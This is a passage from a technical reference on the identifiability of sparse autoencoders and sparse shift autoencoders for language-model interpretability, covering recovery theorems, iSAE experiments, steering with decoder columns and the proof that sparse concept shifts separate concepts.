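
The proof shows that no other weights would do better. Let $\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{D}$ be the matrix that maps a true code to the values just before ReLU.

- When only latent $j$ is active, with value 1, its output must be 1, so $P_{jj} = 1$.
- When latents $i$ and $j$ are both active with value 1, the output of $j$ is $P_{jj} + P_{ji}$. This must also be 1, so $P_{ji} = 0$.
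- The same holds for every pair, so $\mathbf{P}$ is the identity matrix and has rank $N$, the number of latents.
- But $\mathbf{P}$ passes through an activation with only $M$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $M$. An overcomplete dictionary has $N > M$, which is a contradiction.

TopK encoders have the same limitation, since TopK leaves the values that it keeps unchanged.

The theorem covers only the recovery of exact values in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out an encoder that recovers most codes approximately. Earlier studies had proved such results for randomly drawn codes, provided training starts close enough to the true dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues accept these results and point out that an encoder with several steps can also avoid the limitation.

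Their experiments suggest that the gap matters for typical codes too. They generated codes with 3 active latents out of 16 and projected them into 8 dimensions. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer reached an MCC almost 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising each code separately did best. In a larger test with 1,000 latents, 200 dimensions and known codes, the SAE encoder trailed by slightly more.

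O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 activations and tested how well automatic explanations of 500 latents from each predicted when those latents were active. The median score was 0.83 for the autoencoder with a hidden layer in its encoder and about 0.6 for the standard SAE. The third kind, which optimises each code separately, scored no better than the standard SAE, a result they attribute to poor tuning. So more accurate inference doesn't always make latents easier to explain, and a latent with a good explanation may not be a true concept of the model.

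### What the recovery theorems assume

Several theorems nevertheless guarantee that sparse methods recover a unique dictionary. The one in *Position* comes from older work on dictionary learning and relies on the spark condition. A dictionary satisfies this condition at level $k$ if two different codes with at most $k$ active latents never give the same activation. If two dictionaries both satisfy it and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, with at most $k$ active latents per activation, they are the same up to the order and scale of their columns.

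The theorem guarantees sufficient variety with a set of $k\binom{N}{k}^2$ codes. For $N = 16{,}384$ latents with $k = 20$ active, this is about $10^{133}$ codes, while *Position* trained on 500 million tokens. Far fewer codes may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*Position* argues that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the spark condition, because the encoder learns to recover the code that the decoder used to build an activation. If it recovered every code with $k$ active latents, the dictionary would satisfy the condition. But the argument of O'Neill and colleagues shows that a one-layer encoder can't recover all of these codes exactly if the dictionary is overcomplete. The encoder therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary satisfies the condition, although it may still do so, as most random dictionaries do in at least $2k$ dimensions.

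In small simulations, the theory worked well. With 16 true directions in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. However, these TopK SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct $K$. When *Position* gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true directions, its match to the true directions was still 0.95, but the agreement between runs fell to 0.77. An SAE with spare latents can duplicate or vary some directions, and each run does so differently. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, the match to the true directions was 0.75 and the agreement between runs was 0.60.

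*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery under much narrower conditions. There must be at least as many latents as concepts, almost every activation must contain only one concept, and any two concept directions must be at least 90 degrees apart. The 120-degree example satisfies the last condition. Its encoder was correct for single concepts but halved the values when two were present, an effect the paper calls feature shrinking. The angle condition is restrictive because a space of $M$ dimensions can hold at most $2M$ such directions. In Pythia-160M this allows 1,536 concepts, less than a tenth of the number of latents in *Position*'s SAEs.

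*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does not require knowing the number of concepts. It caps the number of concepts in each activation, requires at least as many activations as concepts, and adds conditions that make the table of concept values approximately invertible. Each concept's direction is then approximately a weighted sum of activations. Under these conditions, the data determine the smallest set of concepts that explains them. Its theorem, like the others, assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

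### An SAE designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, combined these ideas in a modified SAE, the identifiable SAE (iSAE). Their impossibility theorem shows why a stable dictionary isn't enough. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that is also continuous, is equally sparse and reconstructs the data equally well, but activates different latents on some inputs. The construction resembles the example with polite French. It starts from two perpendicular columns and adds a near-copy of each, so that any combination of the originals is also a combination of the copies.

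The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. The constructed dictionary is very unusual, because all its columns lie in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are active latents. For the SAEs in the paper, this would mean 4,096 columns in a 40-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space. The paper claims in its abstract to show theoretically that SAEs are highly unstable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

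For a positive result, Nelson and colleagues replace the restricted isometry property with an approximate version that is practical to measure because it covers only the groups of decoder columns that matter for the data. Each group corresponds to a set $S$ of the latents active in at least one of two independently drawn activations. The decoder only has to approximately preserve the length of codes on $S$, which is enough to tell the two observed codes apart.

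To measure how far a dictionary is from this ideal, they compute

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}(\lambda_i - 1)^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the columns in $S$. If the columns have length 1, this equals the sum of the squared cosine similarities over all ordered pairs of different columns, divided by the number of columns. It is 0 when all columns in $S$ are perpendicular. For two columns with a similarity of 0.5, it is 0.25.

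Their main theorem concerns two SAEs that both satisfy the approximate property and reconstruct nearly every activation to within an error $\epsilon$. It also requires that no two latents always occur together, that each latent is sometimes the only one two activations share, and that the values of the active latents vary freely enough. Under these conditions, the dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs agree up to order, sign and a small error that vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. When Nelson and colleagues later formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varying values was too weak and repaired it. The theorem covers agreement between runs and doesn't show that the latents are the model's true concepts.

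The iSAE differs from a TopK SAE in up to three ways:

- **Signed latents.** A TopK SAE normally allows only positive values, so it needs two opposite columns to represent a concept that can go either way. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute terms, together with their signs.
- **A penalty on overlap.** The loss includes $R(S)$, computed for the $2k$ latents with the largest values before the others are set to zero.
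- **A stronger encoder.** The iSAE-ME variant refines its code in five steps, $\mathbf{h}^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}(\mathbf{S}\mathbf{h}^{(t-1)} + \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{b}))$, starting from zero. The matrix $\mathbf{S}$ is learned and can correct for overlapping directions.

In the 120-degree example, repeating the encoding step can correct the halved values. After the first step gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), the encoder can subtract this code's reconstruction from the input, encode the remainder and add the result to the code. With ReLU, the two values then go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approach 1.

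The changes worked very well on synthetic data. Nelson and colleagues generated activations in 768 dimensions from 4,096 random directions and trained several SAEs of each kind. The average similarity of the dictionaries rose from 0.61 with TopK to 0.94 with AbsTopK and 0.999 with the stronger encoder. The comparison somewhat favors AbsTopK, because the true codes included negative values, which TopK can express only with extra columns.

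To test the encoders separately, the researchers also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds each code one direction at a time. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in at least one. With the AbsTopK dictionaries, the overlap was 0.91 for matching pursuit and 0.49 for the SAEs' own encoders, so much of the instability came from the amortisation gap. The stronger encoder raised the overlap to 0.997.

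Real activations gave a mixed picture. The SAEs for Pythia-160M had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, and trained on 512 million tokens:

| Variant | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents | Difference between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
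| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active latents for a typical token, even though their dictionaries look similar. The simple change to AbsTopK raised this to about 31 and gave the most stable SAE on all three measures. Adding the overlap penalty reduced stability. The stronger encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least similar dictionaries, so no variant was best at both reconstruction and stability. On DINOv2, a vision model, the iSAE had the highest overlap of active latents (0.585, compared with 0.519 for TopK) but also the highest reconstruction error.

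The penalty reduced the overlap between dictionary columns, as intended. On Pythia-160M, $R(S)$ was 0.183 for TopK and 0.114 for the iSAE. A set of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.103, so even the TopK columns overlap only moderately more than random ones on average. However, a few columns could still be nearly parallel, and the theorem depends on the worst combination in each set.

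Matching pursuit also behaved differently on real activations, where its codes agreed less between runs than those of the SAE encoders for every variant. The amortisation gap therefore can't fully explain unstable codes in real models. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, and say the SAEs may also be too small. The instability may not matter much for some uses, since all four variants had an accuracy of about 0.91 in a test of how well latents detect chosen concepts.

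### Changing the model to fit the SAE

Another option is to adapt the language model to the SAE. When an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, the model predicts text less well. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) keeps a trained SAE fixed and fine-tunes the model around it with low-rank adaptation, which trains only small additions to the weights. This removed 30% to 55% of the extra prediction loss for SAEs from Gemma Scope. A smaller loss means the SAE leaves out less of what the adapted model needs, but it doesn't make the SAE's code unique.

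Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, added a condition on the dictionary by penalizing the squared inner products between its columns. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, under this penalty. They then fixed the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems. As the penalty increased, the columns became closer to perpendicular, while accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems didn't change significantly.

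Miller and colleagues measured how cleanly they could exchange one latent for another, not whether two training runs agree. After they swapped the latent for one first name with that for another, the strongest penalty raised the share of answers with the correct new name from 62% to 75%. They describe their method only as a possible route to better identifiability. Barez and colleagues write that this approach improves identifiability because activations then have a unique and recoverable code, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The penalty also controls only the average overlap between columns, so some pairs can still be nearly parallel.

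Even if fine-tuning makes the code unique, the code describes the adapted model. It may not describe how the original model represented the same texts, which is usually what interpretability researchers want to know.

### How often do the conditions hold?

Exact or nearly exact reconstruction seems to be the hardest condition to meet. On synthetic data, runs agreed almost perfectly when the squared error was 0.001. On Pythia-160M, even the best variant had an error of 0.148 on activations scaled to length 1. Imperfect training may explain part of this error, but it may also be that real activations are not sums of 40 fixed directions. In that case, a better optimiser would not bring the error close to zero, and the theorems would guarantee little.

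The right number of latents is also unknown. *Position*'s simulations suggest that a single dictionary can be too large for some groups of concepts and too small for others. SAEs use more latents for common concepts, possibly more than needed, while many rare concepts share a few.

*Position* found that in Pythia-160M, latents that were active more often were more similar between runs. Latents active on more than about 27,000 of every million tokens had an average similarity of 0.96, but there were only 33 of them. The largest group, about 10,000 latents active on roughly 50 to 1,200 tokens per million, averaged 0.84. The rarest, active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, averaged 0.51. A standard SAE is therefore more trustworthy for common concepts, for which labelled examples are also easier to find, than for rare ones that a researcher might not discover any other way.

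## How does a sparse shift autoencoder work?

Standard SAEs need overcomplete dictionaries because a language model represents so many concepts, and much of their instability comes from that. An SSAE models only the concepts that change within pairs of texts, which may be few enough for a dictionary that is not overcomplete. The procedure is short:

1. Collect pairs of texts.
2. Run the language model on both texts and keep the last token's activation at the final layer.
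3. Subtract the first activation from the second.
4. Train an encoder and a decoder to reproduce these differences from a sparse code.
5. Use the decoder's columns as steering vectors.

The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

### From texts to differences

Joshi and colleagues describe a pair of texts as the result of two random draws. The first determines the set $S$ of concepts that will change. The second determines the two texts' concept values, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{c}}$, which are the same for every concept outside $S$.

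Social media posts and their replies could serve as pairs, but most pairs in the original experiments were more controlled. In the dataset names below, the first number is how many concepts vary across the whole dataset, and the second is the most that change in any one pair.

| Dataset | Typical pair |
|---|---|
| LANG(1,1) | an English word for a household object and its French translation |
| GENDER(1,1) | "groom" and "bride" |
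| BINARY(2,2) | "brother" and "sister", or "Taureau" and "Cow" |
| CORR(2,1) | "Engineer" and "Ingenieur", or "Teacher" and "Enseignant" |
| CAT(135,3) | "spherical green mug" and "pyramidal pink mug" |
| TruthfulQA | a question with a popular false answer, and the same question with the correct one |

In CAT, each change between two values, such as green to pink, is a separate concept. Each of the three attributes has ten values, which gives 45 possible changes per attribute and 135 in total. Only BINARY and CAT contain pairs in which several concepts change at once. The word lists have some errors. For example, the sample for CORR, which should vary only in language, includes "headmaster" and "headmistress".

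*From Isolation to Entanglement* used random pairing instead. It generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and paired each with another drawn uniformly from the same set. Voice and tense have two values each, sentiment three and domain four. If all values are equally common and independent, two random sentences differ on average in ½ + ½ + ⅔ + ¾, or about 2.4, of the four concepts. Random pairs are easy to make, but here their shifts are not very sparse.

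Texts of different lengths have different numbers of token activations, so the method needs one vector per text before it can subtract. The last token is a natural choice because each activation in these models can depend only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole text. Joshi and colleagues use the final layer because, by the earlier theorem, independently trained models have the same activations there up to a linear map. In Gemma-2-2B this is layer 25, counting from zero.

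### Why the unchanged concepts cancel

Write $\boldsymbol{\delta}^c = \tilde{\mathbf{c}} - \mathbf{c}$ for the concept shift and $\boldsymbol{\delta}^z = \tilde{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}$ for the activation shift. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation shift splits into a part from the varying concepts $V$ and a part from all the others, $\bar V$:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^z = \mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\delta}^c = \mathbf{A}_V\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V + \mathbf{A}_{\bar V}\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_{\bar V} = \mathbf{A}_V\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V.$$

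The last step holds because concepts outside $V$ never change within a pair, so $\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_{\bar V}$ is zero. These concepts may still differ between pairs. For example, one pair can be about law and another about cooking, as long as both texts in each pair share a topic.

For example, let the three directions at 120 degrees be $\mathbf{a}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{a}_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $\mathbf{a}_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. A single activation in this plane cannot determine three concept values. But suppose that the third concept never changes within a pair, and that the concept values in one pair go from (0, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 1). The activations are (−1, 0) and (1.5, −0.87), and their difference is (2.5, −0.87). The only combination of $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$ that gives this difference is $2\mathbf{a}_1 - \mathbf{a}_2$, so the first concept rose by 2 and the second fell by 1.

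A fixed matrix can compute these two numbers for every pair. This removes the obstacle that makes one-layer SAE encoders inexact, which arises only when a dictionary has more columns than the activation has dimensions. But the matrix gives wrong answers if the third concept changes. A rise of 1 in that concept shifts the activation by $\mathbf{a}_3$, which equals $-\mathbf{a}_1 - \mathbf{a}_2$, so the code would show a fall of 1 in each of the other two concepts.

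### The encoder, the decoder and the objective

Both halves of the SSAE are affine, meaning that each multiplies by a matrix and adds an offset:

$$r(\boldsymbol{\delta}^z) = \mathbf{b}_e + \mathbf{W}_e(\boldsymbol{\delta}^z - \mathbf{b}_d), \qquad q(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{b}_d + \mathbf{W}_d\mathbf{h}.$$

The code $\mathbf{h} = r(\boldsymbol{\delta}^z)$ is an estimate of the concept shift $\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V$. The encoder has no ReLU or similar function, so a latent can be negative. Latents need to take both signs because a concept can increase or decrease from one text to the next.

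The decoder's offset $\mathbf{b}_d$ can absorb the average shift. With random pairs, this average is close to zero because each change is equally likely in either direction. But in TruthfulQA the false answer always comes first, so the offset could absorb part of the shift towards truth that a latent should represent.

Training looks for the encoder and decoder that solve

$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta}^z - q(r(\boldsymbol{\delta}^z))\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\boldsymbol{\delta}^z)\|_0 \le \beta.$$

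The expression $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero latents, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The constraint limits the average number of active latents, so a single pair may exceed the limit. In the identifiability proof, $\beta$ is the true average number of changed concepts. BINARY has equal numbers of pairs that change only gender, only language, or both, so its $\beta$ would be (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33.

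Gradient methods cannot work with this count, because reducing a latent from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count unchanged. In practice, Joshi and colleagues replace the count with the sum of the latents' absolute values and require $\mathbb{E}\,\|r(\boldsymbol{\delta}^z)\|_1 \le \beta$. The proof does not cover this replacement.

The replacement also means that the sum can fall without fewer latents being active. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder column halves the sum but leaves the reconstruction the same. To prevent this, training rescales every decoder column to length 1 at each step. The workshop version also applied batch normalisation after the encoder, which gives each latent a standard spread across a batch. The ICML version uses layer normalisation, which standardises the entries of a single vector.

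### Why a constraint instead of a penalty?

A ReLU SAE adds $\lambda\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$ to its loss, and the user picks $\lambda$. Joshi and colleagues object that the link between $\lambda$ and the resulting sparsity is complicated, so a small change in $\lambda$ can change the solution a great deal. A constraint lets the user set the sparsity level directly. This advantage is smaller once the sum of absolute values replaces the count of nonzero entries, because someone who expects three concepts to change per pair must also know how large the changes are to choose the bound $\beta$.

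A constraint can also avoid the shrinkage that a penalty causes. Suppose one latent has the true value 1 in every pair and a column of length 1. With a penalty, the loss is $(1-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is smallest at $h = 1 - \lambda/2$. Any positive $\lambda$ therefore makes the latent too small, and $\lambda = 0.2$ gives 0.9. With the constraint $h \le \beta$, the latent can reach 1 if $\beta = 1$, but it stops at 0.9 if $\beta = 0.9$. So a constraint avoids shrinkage only when $\beta$ is large enough, and a $\beta$ that is too large allows mixed codes.

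To enforce the constraint, training looks for a saddle point of the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{r,q}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta}^z - q(r(\boldsymbol{\delta}^z))\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\,\|r(\boldsymbol{\delta}^z)\|_1 - \beta\right).$$

This looks like the penalised loss, but $\lambda$ changes during training. It rises while the code exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while the code is below it.

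Minimising and maximising at the same time can make training circle the solution or drift away from it. A toy example is the objective $x\lambda$, minimised over $x$ and maximised over $\lambda$, ignoring the limit on $\lambda$. Its saddle point is at $x = \lambda = 0$. Starting from $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, an ordinary gradient step of size 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), slightly farther from the saddle point. The extragradient method treats that step as a trial. It computes the gradient at the trial point and applies it from the starting point, which leads to (0.99, 0.1), slightly closer to the saddle point than the start. ExtraAdam combines this method with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Joshi and colleagues use the implementation in cooper, a library for constrained optimisation.

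### Training and choosing the settings

A training run for the original SSAEs takes 5 to 45 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The semi-synthetic datasets have roughly 100 to 200 pairs each, and training uses batches of 32. In practice the code has as many latents as the activation has entries, because nobody knows the number of varying concepts in advance. For Gemma-2-2B that means 2,304 latents, while the differences from 200 pairs can span at most 200 dimensions.

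*From Isolation to Entanglement* trained sparse shift autoencoders at a larger scale, with settings close to those of its SAEs, which it trained for 10,000 steps in batches of 128. It reports that about 99% of latents were inactive on Pythia-70M and 91% to 92% on Gemma-2-2B. An affine encoder rarely outputs exactly zero on real activations, so these percentages depend on how close to zero a latent's value must be to count as inactive.

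The sparsity level and learning rate must be chosen without labels to score the results. Reconstruction error doesn't help much, since mixed codes can do equally well on it. Joshi and colleagues instead use the median MCC between training runs, known as the Unsupervised Diversity Ranking (UDR) score. The reasoning is that a loose constraint admits many mixed codes, and different random seeds will usually lead to different ones. Fewer codes satisfy a tighter constraint, so the runs should agree more.

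But if the constraint is too tight, all runs might merge the same two concepts and still agree. Joshi and colleagues check separately that reconstruction error is close to zero, which shows that the network has not collapsed.

### Finding out what a latent means

To steer with latent $k$, a user adds a multiple of column $k$ of $\mathbf{W}_d$ to an activation. The column's sign is arbitrary, and its length is always 1, so the length does not indicate how large a natural change would be. The user therefore has to try several strengths in both directions and read the generated text.

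Joshi and colleagues did this with a vector from an SSAE trained on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B the opening "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to" and generated three continuations at each strength:

| Strength | Gender of the physicist in the three continuations |
|---|---|
| 0 | male in all three |
| 0.5 | male in all three |
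| 1 | female in one, male in two |
| 2 | female in all three |
| 5 | male in one, female in one; one starts in Japanese with the word for "she" |

A reader would conclude that the column represents gender, that adding positive multiples of it shifts the text towards "she", and that a strength of 5 is too high. Even at strength 2, the text has grammatical errors, and in one continuation the physicist works late "to her latest scientific breakthrough". This may be because the column is added after the final layer, when the model only rescales the activation and compares it with a vector for each possible next token. Adding the same column therefore favours the same words, such as "her", whether or not they fit the sentence.

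If some labels are available, the user can instead look for the latent that correlates most strongly with a concept. For pairs, a suitable label is the change in the concept, such as 1 for English to French, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no change. The labels only name a direction that the SSAE has already learned, so this may require fewer labels than training a probe. However, searching through many latents produces chance matches. With 200 pairs and 2,304 latents unrelated to the concept, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.28.

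### Could a standard SAE encode the differences?

Large SAEs already exist for many models, but giving them the differences directly doesn't work. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They took the mean difference over 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with an SAE from Gemma Scope.

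The two most active latents had values of 95.0 and 36.3. The same two were most active for a vector of zeros, with values of 89.1 and 35.9, so the code mainly reflected the encoder's offsets. Ordinary activations contain a large component that is present regardless of the text, and the SAE learns offsets to compensate for it. Subtracting one activation from another removes this component but leaves the offsets, and scaling up the difference doesn't restore the component.

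The SAE also cannot give latents negative values. Of the latents that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the desired behaviour. These should be negative in the code for the difference, but the SAE can only set them to zero. Worse, a decrease in one latent can look like an increase in another whose direction is nearly opposite. Mayne and colleagues found such a pair, with a cosine similarity of −0.82, in which the SAE activated a latent that had little to do with either kind of prompt.

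They suggest encoding both texts and subtracting the codes, which keeps the inputs similar to the SAE's training data and allows negative values. For the SSAE's affine encoder, subtracting after encoding instead of before changes the result only by a constant offset, because $r(\tilde{\mathbf{z}}) - r(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{W}_e\boldsymbol{\delta}^z$. For an SAE, the order matters more, and nothing in SAE training makes the difference between two codes sparse. If the SAE describes one French text with a "French" latent and the other with "polite French", the subtraction shows two changes even though there may have been none.

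An SAE gets a training example from every token, whereas an SSAE gets one from each pair of texts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* trained its TopK SAEs on one billion tokens.

| | Sparse shift autoencoder | Standard sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | difference between the last-token activations of two texts | activation of one token |
| Nonlinearity | none in the affine encoder | ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU |
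| Sign of the code | positive or negative | usually non-negative |
| Dictionary width | number of varying concepts in theory, dimension of the activation in practice | usually many times the dimension of the activation |
| Data needed | pairs of texts in which only some concepts change; 100 to 200 pairs in the small experiments | unlabelled text, often hundreds of millions of tokens or more |
| What is sparse | the concepts that change within a pair | the concepts present at a token |
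| Output | directions of change, for use as steering vectors | a description of each token's activation, and a dictionary of directions |

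## Why does sparsity of the shifts separate the concepts?

An SSAE has to reconstruct every activation shift with, on average, no more active latents than changed concepts. Perfect reconstruction forces the learned directions to be weighted sums of the true ones, but a learned direction can still mix several concepts, as in the 45-degree rotation. The limit on active latents rules out this mixing. A latent that combines language and sentiment becomes active whenever either one changes, so a mixed code needs more active latents than a code with one latent per concept.

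Joshi and colleagues prove in two steps that sparsity of the shifts separates the concepts. Proposition 1 uses reconstruction alone and gives identifiability up to a linear map. Proposition 2 adds the sparsity constraint and gives identifiability up to permutation and scaling.

### The four assumptions

Besides the usual unlimited data and perfect training, the proof assumes a code with exactly $|V|$ latents. It also makes four assumptions about the language model and the pairs, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of all sets $S$ of changed concepts that occur with positive probability:

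1. Activations are linear in the concepts: $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{c}$.
2. The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent. In other words, $\mathbf{A}_V$ is injective, so two different concept shifts never produce the same activation shift.
3. The concept shifts in the data span the whole space $\mathbb{R}^{|V|}$.
4. The concepts change separately enough and by continuously varying amounts. For every concept $k$ in $V$,

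$$\bigcup_{S\in\mathcal{S}\,:\,k\notin S} S = V\setminus\{k\},$$

and for every $S$ in $\mathcal{S}$, the sizes of the changes have a probability density on $\mathbb{R}^{|S|}$.

Assumption 1 is the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers use to mean either that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions or that a given change in a concept always adds the same vector. Joshi and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent. The first implies the second because changing a concept's weight by a given amount adds a fixed multiple of its direction. Conversely, a smooth map from concepts to activations that adds a fixed vector for every possible concept change must be linear, apart from a constant offset.

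Assumption 2 limits the number of varying concepts to the number of activation dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. The model may represent more concepts in total, since the unchanged ones cancel out of the shifts.

Assumption 3 would fail if, for example, language and sentiment always changed by the same amount, because then only their sum would appear in the data. Assumption 3 matters only for Proposition 1. Assumption 4 already implies it, since changes with a density on $\mathbb{R}^{|S|}$ span that space and the sets $S$ together cover $V$.

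Assumption 4 requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs of texts change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first. For example, the data need pairs where sentiment changes but language doesn't, and pairs where language changes but sentiment doesn't. This condition is weaker than the word "sparse" suggests. If ten concepts vary and every pair changes nine of them, the condition still holds as long as each concept is sometimes the one that stays the same. The concepts also don't have to be independent, since two of them may change together in 99% of pairs.

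Under the density requirement, the sizes of the changes vary continuously, so the probability that two of them cancel exactly in a weighted sum is zero.

### Perfect reconstruction leaves one unknown matrix

The proof of Proposition 1 starts by constructing a solution with zero reconstruction error, using $\mathbf{A}_V$ as the decoder and its pseudo-inverse $\mathbf{A}_V^+$ as the encoder. The columns of $\mathbf{A}_V$ are linearly independent, so $\mathbf{A}_V^+\mathbf{A}_V = \mathbf{I}$. The encoder therefore maps $\mathbf{A}_V\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V$ back to $\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V$, and the decoder reconstructs the shift exactly. Since zero error is achievable, every optimal solution must also have zero error.

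Now take any optimal solution, with encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_e$ and decoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_d$, and ignore the offsets for the moment. Zero error means that

$$\mathbf{A}_V\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V = \mathbf{W}_d\mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{A}_V\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V$$

for every concept shift in the data. By Assumption 3, the data contain $|V|$ linearly independent shifts. Placing them side by side as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{C}$ gives $\mathbf{A}_V\mathbf{C} = \mathbf{W}_d\mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{A}_V\mathbf{C}$. Since $\mathbf{C}$ is invertible, it drops out:

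$$\mathbf{A}_V = \mathbf{W}_d(\mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{A}_V).$$

The matrix in brackets is square, with $|V|$ rows and columns. It must also be invertible. Otherwise it would send some nonzero concept shift to zero, and then $\mathbf{A}_V$ would do the same, which Assumption 2 forbids. Calling its inverse $\mathbf{L}$ gives

$$\mathbf{W}_d = \mathbf{A}_V\mathbf{L}, \qquad \mathbf{h} = \mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{A}_V\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V = \mathbf{L}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V.$$

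So every solution with perfect reconstruction has the true directions and the true concept shifts, but mixed by an unknown matrix. As in the rotation example, reconstruction alone can't narrow down the matrix any further.

### An example with overlapping directions

The following example is an illustration made for this reference. Two concepts vary, sentiment and formality, and an activation has three entries. The directions are $\mathbf{a}_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ for sentiment and $\mathbf{a}_2 = (1, 1, 0)$ for formality, which are 45 degrees apart. A third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third change only formality and a third change both. The sizes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The activation shift is then

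$$\delta_1\mathbf{a}_1 + \delta_2\mathbf{a}_2 = (\delta_1+\delta_2,\ \delta_2,\ 0).$$

Here are three codes that all reconstruct it exactly:

- The true code is $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, with the directions $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$.
- A code with one mixed latent is $(\delta_1+\delta_2, \delta_2)$, with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).
- A fully mixed code is $(\delta_1+\delta_2, \delta_1-\delta_2)$, with the directions (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5, 0).

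If formality changes by 0.6 and nothing else changes, the activation shift is (0.6, 0.6, 0). The true code is (0, 0.6), which has one active latent, while the other two codes are (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.6), which have two each. The table gives the number of active latents for each kind of pair.

| What changes | Share of pairs | True code | One mixed latent | Both latents mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
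| Sentiment only | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Formality only | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 4/3 | 5/3 | 2 |

With $\beta = 4/3$, only the true code satisfies the constraint. The code with one mixed latent violates it because it needs an extra latent whenever formality changes alone. The mixed code may look more natural because it copies the first two entries of the activation shift and its directions are perpendicular, but the true directions aren't perpendicular.

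The same code also shows that a latent can match its concept perfectly and still have a bad steering vector. The second latent equals the change in formality, so their correlation is 1. But its column is (0, 1, 0), which equals $\mathbf{a}_2 - \mathbf{a}_1$, so adding it makes a text more formal and less positive. The mixed latent has the correct column for sentiment, but its correlation with the change in sentiment is 0.71. The MCC of this code is therefore 0.85.

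### The counting argument

The same reasoning works for any number of concepts. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) contains the general proof, which Joshi and colleagues restate as a separate lemma. By this lemma, if $\mathbf{M}$ is an invertible matrix, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is a random vector that satisfies Assumption 4, and $\mathbf{M}\boldsymbol{\delta}$ has on average no more nonzero entries than $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, then $\mathbf{M}$ only reorders and rescales the entries of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$.

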